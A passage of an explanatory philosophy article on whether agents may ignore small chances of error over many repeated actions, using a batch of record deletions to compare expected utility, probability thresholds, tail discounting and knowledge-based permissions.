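# Ignoring small chances of error over a long sequence of actions

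## The permission to ignore a small chance, and what repetition does to it

In decision theory and the ethics of risk, a permission to ignore is any principle that lets an agent leave a small chance of error out of its deliberation. People use such permissions every day. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, mention falling elevators, bursting dams and exploding televisions as dangers that people put out of mind so that they can get on with their lives. As a formal rule, the idea goes back at least to 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that a gambler should count very small probabilities as zero. Risk regulators call a risk *de minimis* when it is so small that a decision-maker may disregard it. The usual examples concern a single decision. If an agent acts hundreds of times under the same permission, it takes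 the small chance each time, and the chance of at least one error over the whole sequence can be large.

Suppose an agent, either a clerk or a program, deletes 500 customer records overnight. It deletes each one on the premise that the record duplicates another, where a *premise* is any proposition the agent relies on in deciding what to do. Each premise has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and if it is false, the agent destroys the only record of a real customer. The agent may ignore any chance below 1 in 100, its *threshold*, so it may make each of the 500 deletions without checking further. But the chance that it destroys at least one real customer's only record that night is about 39 percent.

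The 1 in 1,000 is an *epistemic chance*, meaning how probable something is on the agent's evidence. Record 212 either was or wasn't a duplicate before the agent started work, but evidence such as a matching name and postcode can mislead the agent, because two different customers occasionally share both. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next hour, by contrast, is a physical chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The deletions involve only epistemic chances. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, similarly distinguishes a case for rounding low objective chances down to zero from a case for doing so with low subjective probabilities.

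### Ignoring a chance and accepting it

According to *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022), an agent ignores small chances by setting a probability threshold and treating any possibility below it as having probability zero, while counting the others as usual. The agent presumably then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. So an agent that ignores the chance of error about record 212 reasons exactly as it would if the record were certain to be a duplicate.

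Accepting a chance means weighing it and going ahead anyway. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) gives the example of a patient who may decide to take a medicine with a very high risk of side effects because the expected benefit is great. A patient who ignored the risk would not have weighed it against the benefit.

Both attitudes can lead to the same deletion, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can lead to different choices when a safeguard has little or no downside. Suppose the agent could move each record to a recoverable folder with no downside. If it has merely accepted the risk, it will use the folder, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad outcome is still worse than no chance. If it ignores the risk, it has no reason to prefer the folder. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate this with two playground paints that are identical except that one carries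 an extremely small risk of cancer. A rule that ignores the risk entirely ranks the paints as equally good, which is plainly wrong. Adding a tie-breaker would make the rule favor the safer paint, but not if that paint costs even a cent more.

Setting a numerical limit on risk is different from ignoring small risks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an AI agent act only if the action's expected loss and probability of harm are both within set limits and acting is no worse than abstaining. The gate checks the probability of harm every time, so it accepts some risks without ignoring them. But it checks each action separately, and 500 actions that each fall just under the limit can together carry a large risk.

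### How the total risk grows

Call the chance that the premise of one action is false the *per-step chance*, *p*, and the chance that at least one premise in the whole sequence is false the *total risk*. Suppose the errors are independent, so that finding out about one record would teach the agent nothing about the others. Each premise is true with probability 1 − *p*, all *n* premises are true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the total risk is whatever remains:

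total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small, multiplying it by *n* approximates the total risk. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities*, a blog post by jefftk (2021), shows why by expanding the formula for two tries to 2*p* − *p*². The shortcut gives 2*p*, which is too high only by *p*², the chance that both events happen. For a one-in-a-million risk run twice, the difference is negligible. For two rolls of a die in search of a 1, the shortcut gives 33 percent where the true figure is 31, and for at least one tails in two coin flips, it gives 100 percent where the true figure is 75. The total risk is never more than *np*, even when the errors depend on one another.

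| Deletions | Total risk | Upper bound *np* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 50% |

The total risk passes the threshold of 1 in 100 at the 11th deletion. In general, it passes the threshold after roughly *t*/*p* steps, where *t* is the threshold and *p* is the per-step chance of error, so if *p* is a tenth of *t*, this takes about ten steps. The agent has the same kind of evidence for the 11th record as for the first, and the same chance of being wrong about it.

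The last figure in the right-hand column is also the expected number of errors, since five hundred deletions at 1 in 1,000 each give 0.5. This is higher than the 39.4 percent chance of at least one error because the agent makes more than one error on some nights. It makes no error with probability 60.6 percent, exactly one with probability 30.3 percent, and two or more with probability 9 percent. Expected errors and expected losses can be added up without assuming independence. *CASEL* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that use software tools over long tasks, relies on this. It multiplies the chance that a tool call is invalid by a score between 0 and 1 for how bad the consequences would be. A ledger can then keep a running total, though the agent has only estimates of these quantities.

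Slovic and colleagues applied the formula for independent steps to driving in the United States. They estimated that about 1 trip in 100,000 ends in a disabling injury and about 1 in 3.5 million in a fatal accident. Someone who makes 800 trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 trips, which gives about a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury and about a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident. The researchers then showed 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime ones. About 10 percent (4 of 41) of those who saw the single-trip figures thought the information would change their use of seat belts, whereas 39 percent of those who saw the lifetime figures expected to wear belts more. Each set of figures came with a matching statement for or against belts, so the figures alone may not explain the difference, and the researchers did not observe whether participants'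 belt use changed. The results do at least suggest that people who dismiss a risk per trip may take it seriously over a lifetime.

Crossing the road without looking has the same structure. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis puts the risk of injury at very roughly 8 in a million per crossing, and notes that never looking, as a policy for life, raises the risk by a few orders of magnitude. At his figure, one crossing a day for 50 years carries a total risk of about 14 percent.

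### The puzzle as an argument

For the 500 deletions, the difficulty can take the form of four claims:

1. The agent may ignore each of the 500 chances, because each is small enough.
2. If the agent may ignore each of them, it may ignore all of them together.
3. To ignore all of them is to ignore the total risk.
4. The agent may not ignore the total risk, because it is too large.

The first three claims entail that the agent may ignore a 39.4 percent chance of destroying a real customer's record, which contradicts the fourth. At least one of the four is therefore false, though there is some reason to believe each.

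For the fourth, the best-known case comes from the philosopher Parfit (1984), who imagines nuclear engineers with a policy of ignoring every chance at or below one in a million. Suppose each component in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each (the numbers are only for illustration), there are 100,000 such chances a day and a million in ten days, by which time a catastrophe is more likely than not. Nobody would accept the engineers' excuse that each chance had been too small to consider.

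Expected utility theory avoids the puzzle by rejecting the first claim. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, states the theory in its utilitarian form: add up the possible benefits of an act, subtract the possible costs, and multiply each by the chance that the act will produce it. The agent should choose the act with the highest total, and no chance is too small to count. Suppose a correct deletion is worth 50 cents and a wrong one costs $100. One deletion then has an expected value of 0.999 × $0.50 − 0.001 × $100, or about 40 cents, and all 500 together are worth about $200, so the agent should accept the risk and go ahead. If a wrong deletion costs $1,000 instead, a single deletion has an expected value of about minus 50 cents, and the agent should not make even one, although the chance of error is well below its threshold. Repetition creates no special difficulty, because the calculation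 already includes every chance. If losses don't simply add up, for instance because the first destroyed record triggers a large fine and later ones cost nothing further, the agent has to use the 39.4 percent chance of at least one error directly, which the theory also allows.

An agent who follows expected utility theory can never drop anything from consideration, and few people can deliberate like that. People ordinarily do what *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* calls uncertainty reduction. They turn many unsettled questions into probabilities, or into plain beliefs such as that it will rain tomorrow, because the situation would otherwise be too complex to grasp. The theory also gives odd advice when the stakes are enormous. In Pascal's Mugging, which Barrington retells, a stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. However little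 Pascal believes him, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet the act with the highest expected utility. Pascal can keep his wallet if he ignores the chance that the stranger is telling the truth.

Parfit holds that people can usually ignore a very small chance. His 1981 letter makes an exception for acts that may affect a very large number of people, and his 1984 book adds another for chances that someone will take a very large number of times. On this view, an agent with one record to delete could ignore a small chance of error, but an agent with 500 might not be able to. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject the permission more thoroughly, because they think no threshold belongs in a theory of how to choose. A threshold applied locally can ignore a near-certain death, since each group of people exposed to a hazard may face only a negligible share of the risk. Applying it globally requires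 a forecast of everything else that will happen, which no ordinary decision-maker can supply. They returned to this dilemma in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), after Aven and Seif had defended the principle as useful in practice.

Those who want to keep the permission have to reject a later claim on the list. Applying a probability threshold to the total risk as well as to each chance means rejecting the second claim, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 is below the threshold but the total risk of 39.4 percent is above it. The standard formal version, de minimis expected utility theory, drops outcomes below the threshold and maximises expected utility over the rest, so its verdict depends on how the outcomes are divided.

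If the permission rests on knowledge, an agent may ignore the chance of being wrong about anything it knows. The answer then depends on *multi-premise closure*, the principle that someone who knows several propositions and competently deduces a conclusion from them knows the conclusion. An agent that accepts closure, and knows of each record that it is a duplicate, can come to know that all 500 are, so the fourth claim must be rejected. Without closure, the second claim must be rejected instead.

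The fourth claim is also the one that fails if the permission is based on normality. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a threshold based on *normic risk* rather than probability. An outcome's normic risk is higher the less special explanation it would need. If each mistaken deletion would need some special explanation, so would at least one mistake among the 500. The total risk can then stay low enough to ignore even as the probability of a mistake rises.

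If the permission rests on the effort of checking, the answer depends on whether one safeguard can cover the whole batch. If every record needs its own check, 500 checks take 500 times as much effort as one, and a total risk that looks alarming may still not be worth the effort of removing. That again counts against the fourth claim. If one easy backup would protect the whole batch, each chance may be too small to justify the backup while all of them together easily justify it, and the second claim fails.

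The third claim looks like arithmetic. An agent that counts each chance of error as zero must count their sum as zero, and the total risk cannot exceed the sum. Resisting the claim requires limiting the permission to ignore a chance to a single decision. The agent could then ignore the chance of error when it decides about record 212 and still consider the total risk when it decides whether to run the batch. But this requires a decision about the batch, and an agent that receives the 500 records one at a time, without ever seeing the full list, may never make one.

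## Probability thresholds and how outcomes are divided

An agent has to decide how to divide up the possible outcomes before it can apply a probability threshold, even if it sees the full list of 500 records and decides about the whole night's work at once. One possible outcome is that record 212 belonged to a real customer and the other 499 were duplicates, which has a probability of about 0.06 percent. The broader outcome that at least one of the 500 belonged to a real customer has a probability of 39.4 percent. Only the narrower outcome falls below a threshold of 1 in 100.

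Smith's formal version of the threshold rule, *de minimis expected utility theory*, makes it clear where the division enters. The agent lists the outcomes that an action *A* could have and deletes every outcome *O* whose probability given *A*, written Pr(*O* | *A*), is below the threshold *t*. It then scales up the remaining probabilities until they again sum to one, and uses them to average the utilities *u*(*O*):

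DEU(*A*) = Σ Pr(*O* | *A*) · *u*(*O*) ÷ Σ Pr(*O* | *A*)

Both sums include only the outcomes with Pr(*O* | *A*) ≥ *t*. The agent may choose the action with the highest DEU. Smith leaves open whether it may also choose by ordinary expected utility, since an agent that may ignore a risk doesn't have to ignore it. For a single deletion and a threshold of 1 in 100, the calculation leaves out the error and raises the chance of success from 99.9 to 100 percent. If a correct deletion is worth 50 cents, the act is then worth exactly 50 cents, however bad a wrong deletion would be.

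### What the threshold is for

Smith motivates the rule with cases in which one very unlikely outcome outweighs all the others in the expected utility calculation. In his version of Pascal's Mugging, a stranger threatens to order a nuclear strike unless Smith hands over his wallet. If there is a one in a billion chance that the threat is real, and the strike would kill several billion people, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation, so expected utility theory requires him to hand it over. A threshold excludes the strike from the calculation at the start, however bad it would be.

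His other case concerns people who would never kill one person to spare others a mild headache, however many others there were. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can represent that preference only by making a death infinitely bad. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a death is then infinitely bad, so these people could never drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill someone. With a probability threshold, they may make the trip if the chance of a fatal crash is below it.

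Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, draws a similar lesson from the St. Petersburg game, in which a player wins $2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on flip *n*. Each prize adds $1 to the expected payoff (half of $2, a quarter of $4 and so on without end), so a person who maximises expected money would pay any finite price to play. Monton objects that such people will, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Ignoring outcomes with a probability below 1 in 100 excludes every prize above $64 and makes the game worth about $6.10.

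### The disjunction problem

Smith doesn't think the rule of ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold works as it stands, partly because what it permits can depend on how outcomes are divided. Suppose he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and one in 10,000 houses of the same age and area has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. Drilling therefore has a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing blue dust and a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing brown dust. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000 and he lists the two kinds separately, he ignores both and is allowed to drill. If he lists them as one outcome, asbestos dust of either kind, its probability is 1 in 10,000, so he has to count it, and he isn't allowed to drill if the harm is bad enough.

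If a rule ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, what it ignores can depend on how outcomes are divided. For example, "the wall is blue or brown" can lie above the threshold when "the wall is blue" and "the wall is brown" each lie below it, even though the wall and the evidence about it are the same. This is the *disjunction problem*. Expected utility theory avoids it because a merged outcome gets the probability-weighted average of its parts' utilities, so the total stays the same.

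The 500 deletions have the same problem on a larger scale. A night with no errors has a probability of 60.6 percent. A night with one particular error and no others has a probability of 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.06 percent, and a night with two particular errors is 999 times less likely again. If the agent lists each such history separately, it ignores every history that contains an error and treats a task with a total risk of 39.4 percent as free of risk. If it groups those histories as "at least one error", they form a single outcome with a probability of 39.4 percent, which it does not ignore.

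If a correct deletion is worth 50 cents and a wrong one costs $1,000, the batch has an ordinary expected value of about minus $250.

| How the agent divides the outcomes | What drops out at 1 in 100 | Value of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Each exact set of wrong deletions separately | Every night with an error (39.4%) | +$250 |
| By the number of wrong deletions | Nights with four or more (0.2%) | −$244 |
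| No errors, or at least one | Nothing | −$250 |

An agent that works through the records in order might well consider each possible error separately, and describing the errors that way makes the batch look safe.

### Dividing the outcomes more finely

When two descriptions lead to different decisions, perhaps we should use the finer one, because it contains more information. Smith considers this reply and notes that it would at least settle the asbestos case, in favor of drilling. It would also settle the deletion case in favor of running the batch, which is an unattractive result.

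The outcomes in both examples can be described in more detail than whether they involve asbestos or customer records. Drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete, and Smith could distinguish millions of possible outcomes by the exact quantity and composition of the dust, each with a probability below the threshold. The rule then removes all of them, which leaves no probability to scale up. The formula divides zero by zero, so the value of drilling is undefined.

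The same can happen to the deletions. Suppose the batch is equally likely to finish in any of 100 different seconds, whether or not it contains errors. If the agent counts each finishing time as a separate outcome, the error-free night splits into 100 outcomes of about 0.6 percent each. These all fall below the 1 percent threshold, so the agent ignores them along with the errors. A longer list of records has the same effect even if the agent doesn't separate outcomes by finishing time. At 4,603 records, the chance of making no error at all falls below 1 percent, so every exact history of the run is below the threshold.

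In a blog post, Pruss (2022) describes a game that raises the same problem. A random process picks a whole number from −1 to some large *N*, and the player receives that many dollars. With *N* = 198 there are 200 equally likely results, worth $98.50 on average, and the worst loses a dollar. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result has a probability of only 0.5 percent, so an agent who ignores results less likely than 1 in 100 has nothing left to evaluate. Pruss also considers a more charitable reading, on which the agent deletes improbable results only until their total probability reaches the threshold. He objects that this doesn't settle which results to delete. The agent could start with the worst results, which removes the only possible loss, or with the best, which removes the largest prizes.

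Another possible repair is to make the threshold relative, so that an outcome is dropped only if its probability is less than, for example, a hundredth of the probability of some other outcome. The most probable outcome is then always kept, so the value is always defined. But this doesn't solve the problem with the deletions. However long the list, the error-free history is the most probable one, and any history with exactly one error is 999 times less probable. The relative rule would therefore treat a run of 4,603 deletions as error-free, even though it has a 99 percent chance of containing an error.

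### Kosonen's versions of discounting

Kosonen (2022), in her Oxford philosophy thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, works through a series of more careful rules, starting from *naive discounting*, which is the same procedure as Smith's. She suggests that the least arbitrary way to divide outcomes is by preference, so that two outcomes count as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This rules out dividing them by clock time, because the agent presumably doesn't care in which second the batch finishes. If it also cares only how many customers it loses, not which ones, it should use the middle row of the table above and reject the batch.

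That result doesn't hold if the 500 customers are worth slightly different amounts, a cent apart. The agent then prefers losing some customers to losing others, so each possible loss is a separate outcome again. The agent ignores every possible night with an error, and the batch's value returns to about plus $250. Differences of a few cents shouldn't decide whether an agent may ignore a 39.4 percent chance of losing about a thousand dollars or more.

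Naive discounting also treats a ticket with a tiny chance of $1,000,000 as no better than no ticket at all. *Lexical discounting* fixes this by using the small probabilities to break ties. But this works only when there is an exact tie, and Kosonen shows how the rescaling can prevent one. Suppose a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random and the threshold is 3 percent. One gamble pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. An improved gamble is identical except that it pays $100 on 50 as well. The rule ignores the $100 prize in both gambles, because its probability is 1 percent in the original and 2 percent in the improved one. After rescaling, the original is worth 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10, or $5.05, and the improved one 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10, or $5.00. The rule therefore ranks the improved gamble lower, although it never pays less and might pay $90 more.

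*State discounting* deletes improbable states of the world, such as a particular number coming up, instead of improbable outcomes. Since the same states drop out of both gambles, the rescaling no longer favors either, and the tie-breaker picks the right one. The agent still has to decide how to divide the states, however, and if it does this afresh for each pair of options it can go round in a circle. In Kosonen's example, the threshold is 2 percent and there are three options:

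- A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 whatever happens.
- C pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 percent. The agent counts that state, so A wins by $20 to $10. B beats C by $10 to $1, because the only state in which C does better has a probability of 1 percent and the agent ignores it. But C beats A. In that comparison, the numbers 1 and 2 have different consequences, so they are separate states of 1 percent each. The agent ignores both, which leaves C paying $1 where A pays nothing.

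If the agent divides the states once for all three options, B is the best choice. But removing C then makes A better than B, even though the agent was not going to choose C. The agent could instead compare every option with a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing. This avoids the circle but brings back the mistake about the improved gamble.

### Cutting off the tails

Kosonen's more plausible versions use the probability of an outcome *at least* as good or as bad as a given one. In *stochastic discounting*, the agent multiplies the smallest possible loss by the probability of losing at least that much. It then adds each further increase in the loss, multiplied by the probability of a loss at least that large, and stops once this probability falls below the threshold. It treats gains in the same way. For the 500 deletions, a single error turns a gain of $250 into a loss of $750.50, and the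 chance of losing at least that much is 39.4 percent. Each further error adds $1,000.50 to the loss. The chance of two or more errors is 9 percent and the chance of three or more is 1.4 percent, so the agent counts both increases. It ignores the increases from a fourth error onward, because the chance of four or more errors is only 0.2 percent. The value of the batch comes out at about minus $248, almost the same as without discounting.

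Kosonen takes *tail discounting* from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. This method orders the outcomes from worst to best and cuts the threshold's worth of probability off each end. With a threshold of 1 percent, the cut at the bad end removes all runs with four or more errors, which have a combined probability of about 0.17 percent. The other 0.83 percent comes from the runs with three errors and is about two thirds of their probability. The cut at the good end takes one percentage point from the error-free runs. The agent then scales the remaining 98 percent up to 100.

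| Wrong deletions | Probability | After cutting both tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 0% |

The chance of at least one error falls only slightly, from 39.4 to 39.1 percent. If each wrong deletion costs $1,000, the batch is worth about minus $228 and the agent should skip it. If each costs $100, the batch is worth about $200 and the agent should go ahead, as expected utility theory also recommends.

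This fixes most of the problems with the simpler rule. Splitting an outcome into equally good parts leaves the parts in the same place in the order, so the agent can't make the risk disappear by listing the errors one by one. If the customers differ by a few cents, the order shifts slightly, but the agent still cuts only 1 percent of the probability from each end. The value can't become undefined, because 98 percent of the probability always remains. Pruss's question was which results to delete, and under this rule the agent deletes the best and the worst.

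Ignoring outcomes at or below a probability threshold can reverse an agent's preferences. Kosonen compares getting nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000. Getting nothing is obviously better. Now suppose each option arises with only a 2 percent probability, and the agent otherwise gets $1. The chance of losing $1,000,000 is then 1 percent, which a 1 percent threshold excludes, so the agent should prefer the version with the gamble, however large the loss is. This kind of mixing makes a large risk small enough to ignore, the opposite of repetition, which makes small risks add up. Kosonen shows that the reversal also lets a trader extract money from the agent through a series of offers.

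### Applying the rule afresh to each act

Tail discounting specifies how to divide a decision's outcomes, but the agent must still determine whether the decision covers one deletion or the whole batch. If it applies the rule to record 212 alone, the only bad outcome has a probability of 0.1 percent and falls entirely within the worst 1 percent. The rule then values the deletion as a certain gain of 50 cents. The same is true of the other 499 records, so the agent makes every deletion in a batch that it should reject as a whole. With a $1,000 loss, the rule allows any batch of up to 19 records and forbids any batch of 20 or more, so the agent could delete all 500 records by splitting them into 27 batches.

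Whether the agent evaluates each act afresh depends on what it counts as the act's outcome. Kosonen distinguishes rules that consider how things turn out overall from *baseline* versions, which consider only the difference an act makes. Suppose the agent judges the 11th deletion by how the whole night will have gone so far, including ten earlier deletions that may have been wrong. The chance of an error is within the 1 percent tail that the agent ignores after ten deletions, but exceeds it after eleven. If each error costs $1,000, ten deletions are worth $5 and eleven are worth about $4.53, so the agent stops at ten even though it never considers the deletions as a batch.

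Counting all risks together may solve the problem of repetition, but it also makes the agent count risks unrelated to its task. As Kosonen points out, someone who already thinks there is a non-negligible chance of going to Heaven can't dismiss a mugger's promise of enormous happiness as an extreme outcome, and may have to pay him. Or suppose an agent ignores the worst 1 percent of outcomes, and there is a 2 percent chance that the server fails overnight and destroys every record. The failure takes up the whole 1 percent, so the agent can't ignore the chance of error in even the first deletion. A baseline version avoids this by subtracting background risks. But if the background includes the deletions already made, their risk is subtracted too.

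Kosonen reports another suggestion, from Monton and N. J. J. Smith (who is not the author of the asbestos case), that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The agent would then consider the batch, provided it knows that there is one.

### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Choosing between one group of people and many is similar to choosing between one act and many. Lundgren and Stefánsson begin with the philosopher Peterson, who rejected three ways of setting a threshold. A fixed number such as one in a million is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a slightly larger risk should matter. The natural level of a hazard is no guide, because some natural hazards, such as radon, are serious. The threshold also can't depend on whether anyone could detect the harm afterwards. A substance that raises the risk of death by half a percentage point produces identifiable victims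 if the risk was close to zero before, but the same increase can't be distinguished from random variation if the risk was 10 percent. Peterson instead proposed a vague threshold, with some risks clearly below it and others clearly above.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague threshold has to depend on context. Peterson assumes nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, but if each of 10²⁰ people faced that risk, it would mean about 100 million deaths. A community of 100 people, by contrast, might sensibly ask whether to disregard a risk as high as 1 in 10,000.

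Suppose that a community of 100 may ignore a risk of 1 in 10,000 to each member, and that a thousand such communities each consider the same chemical. Each has about a 1 percent chance of losing anyone, so each approves it. Across all 100,000 people, about ten will die, and the chance that nobody dies is around 1 in 22,000. By applying the threshold locally, the communities ignore a near-certain death. Preventing this requires a global forecast that includes even other chemicals people may introduce later.

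This is most damaging to the idea that thresholds save effort. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite Adler, who raised lower decision costs as a possible justification for some version of the principle. An agent that has to survey its whole portfolio of risks before it may ignore any of them saves no effort. The dilemma has less force where the agent can see how often it will run the risk. An agent with a list of 500 records can count them and multiply by the risk per record. But it may have more records to delete on other nights. An agent that deletes ten records a night stays under 1 percent every night, and after a year has a 97 percent chance of having destroyed a real customer's record.

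Kosonen accepts something close to the first half of the dilemma and keeps the threshold anyway. In her example, someone fires a gun into the air during a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the chance that the bullet hits somebody is high. If small chances don't count, the shot is better for each person considered separately. She concludes that it can still be worse overall, because the chance that someone is hit is too large to ignore. An agent could say the same about the deletions, but would then have to accept that a set of acts can be unacceptable when each one looks fine.

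### The dominance argument

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a second objection that has nothing to do with adding up. Take two options and three possible states of the world, with numbers for how good each result is:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Option A *statewise dominates* option B because it is at least as good in every state and better in state 3. A good rule for choosing should always rank a dominant option above its rival. But if the probability of state 3 is below the threshold, that state is ignored and the two options come out equally good. The two playground paints are a practical example.

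According to Kosonen, Monton would supplement the threshold with a separate requirement to respect dominance. Monton also argues that violations of dominance shouldn't count heavily against the threshold, because expected utility theory violates dominance too, in cases involving states that are possible but have a probability of zero. Stochastic and tail discounting, with small probabilities as tie-breakers, get simple cases like this one right without a separate requirement.

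Like a tie-breaker, though, a dominance requirement doesn't help once the safer option costs a cent more. If the recoverable folder costs one cent per record, it is worse than deletion whenever the record is a duplicate, so it doesn't dominate. If a wrong deletion costs $1,000, the folder saves a dollar per record in expectation, but an agent that ignores the chance of error each time won't pay for it. Over the whole batch, the agent saves $5 and gives up protection worth $500. Tail discounting applied to the whole batch also gives the right answer, since it still counts most of the expected errors.

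### Who sets the threshold

In reply to worries about the right threshold, Smith says that a decision theory doesn't have to supply one. The threshold is an input, like the agent's utilities, and people's firm judgments about particular cases can help to locate it. If it is clearly reasonable to drive to the pharmacy, for instance, the threshold must be above the chance of killing someone on the way. According to Kosonen, Monton also leaves the threshold to each individual. Kosonen thinks this may be acceptable for a person's own preferences, but less so for judging which prospects are morally better or worse.

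Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that a threshold the agent may adjust in this way gives no guidance, because in practice it lets people exclude pretty much whatever they already thought they should exclude. They direct this at Smith's later theory, which measures risk by abnormality, but it applies equally to a probability threshold. The objection is strongest when the agent moves the threshold from case to case. A threshold fixed in advance does rule some things out, but the question is then whether any single number can work for every case.

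Proposed thresholds vary widely. Kosonen reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet's figure was 1 in 144,768. Monton is willing to ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, and his threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. If each step carried a chance of error at Monton's threshold, it would take about 20 trillion steps for the total risk to reach 1 percent.

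But his threshold lets people ignore very little. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong deletion is far above it, and so is the chance of a fatal accident on a single car trip, which Slovic and colleagues put at about 1 in 3.5 million. A threshold this low protects against muggers with incredible promises and games with astronomical prizes, but it wouldn't let anyone ignore the risk of driving to the pharmacy. Raising it to 1 in a million would let people ignore that risk, but it would also permit the policy of Parfit's nuclear engineers.

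## Relying on what one knows when there are many premises

What an agent knows, instead of a probability threshold, can determine whether the agent may ignore small chances. People often criticise one another for acting without knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, imagine Hannah and Sarah looking for a restaurant where they have a reservation. Hannah picks the wrong street on a hunch. Sarah can fairly say that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there.

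Hawthorne and Stanley's lottery example shows how relying on what one knows differs from ignoring every chance below some threshold. A lottery has 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000, and someone offers a ticket-holder one cent for a ticket. The holder reasons that the ticket will lose, so keeping it brings nothing and selling it brings a cent. Hawthorne and Stanley call this reasoning absurd, and if that is the only prize, the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. An agent that ignores every chance below 1 in 100 has to sell, since the chance of winning is 1 in 10,000. An agent that may ignore only the chance of being wrong about what it knows can keep the ticket, because it doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

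The chance of error about record 212 is ten times the chance of winning that lottery, so it isn't obvious that the agent knows the record is a duplicate. If its only evidence is that 999 in every 1,000 such matches are duplicates, it is in much the same position as the ticket-holder. But if it has compared the two records and found the same order history in both, it might know that they belong to one customer, much as people know from a timetable when their train leaves, although timetables are sometimes wrong. The case for relying on knowledge needs evidence of this second kind, even if that evidence leaves the chance of error at 1 in 1,000.

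### What knowledge permits

*Advice for fallibilists* (Fantl and McGrath 2009) defends *fallibilism*, the view that someone can know a proposition *p* even if there is an epistemic chance for them that *p* is false. Critics have called this mad, because it seems to allow remarks like "I know it's a duplicate, but there's a chance it isn't". Fantl and McGrath answer that knowledge is compatible only with an insignificant chance of error, meaning one that doesn't stand in the way of using *p* as a basis for action and belief.

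This leads to a principle that Littlejohn states in a review of Fantl and McGrath's book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*: if you know *p*, then *p* is *warranted enough* to justify you in doing anything. In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2012) apply the phrase to reasons for belief, and call a proposition warranted enough if no weakness in your epistemic relation to it stops it from being a reason. It may still fail to be a reason for other causes, such as irrelevance. However well an agent knows that record 212 is a duplicate, that is no reason to delete record 213. But if the agent knows that record 212 is a duplicate, the chance of being wrong about this can't be what stops the agent from deleting record 212.

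Hawthorne and Stanley call a choice *p*-dependent if the best option given that *p* is true differs from the best option given that *p* is false. They hold that in such a choice, it is appropriate to treat *p* as a reason for acting if and only if you know *p*. The choice of whether to delete the record is *p*-dependent, since the agent should delete it if it is a duplicate and keep it otherwise. Hawthorne and Stanley also favor a notion of probability on which everything the agent knows has probability 1. If the agent knows that record 212 is a duplicate, deleting it is therefore worth exactly 50 cents, the same value that it has under a probability threshold.

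Agents can still act without knowing. A driver who thinks a restaurant is probably to the left may turn left. If she knows that it is more likely to be there, that can be her reason. A surgeon may be right to perform a dangerous operation, but not for the reason that the patient will survive. Both agents take the chance of error into account and accept it. An agent may leave that chance out of her reasoning only if she knows the premise she is relying on.

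Ross and Schroeder (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, give a similar role to belief. On their account, someone who believes *p* is automatically disposed to treat *p* as true in reasoning, which means ranking options as if *p* were certain. This disposition can be overridden, so someone may check the stove before leaving for a month while still believing that it is off. The disposition explains why people so readily ignore a small chance of error, but it does little to stop them from ignoring it repeatedly. If nothing about record 1 overrides the disposition, nothing about record 500 will either, since the two look alike.

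### The argument from many premises

Suppose the agent has 1,000 records to delete instead of 500. The difficulty for a permission based on knowledge then takes six steps:

1. The agent knows of each of the 1,000 records that it is a duplicate.
2. It competently deduces that all 1,000 are duplicates, and goes on knowing each premise while it does so.
3. Anyone who does this knows the conclusion (multi-premise closure).
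4. So the agent knows that all 1,000 are duplicates.
5. An agent may ignore the chance that something it knows is false.
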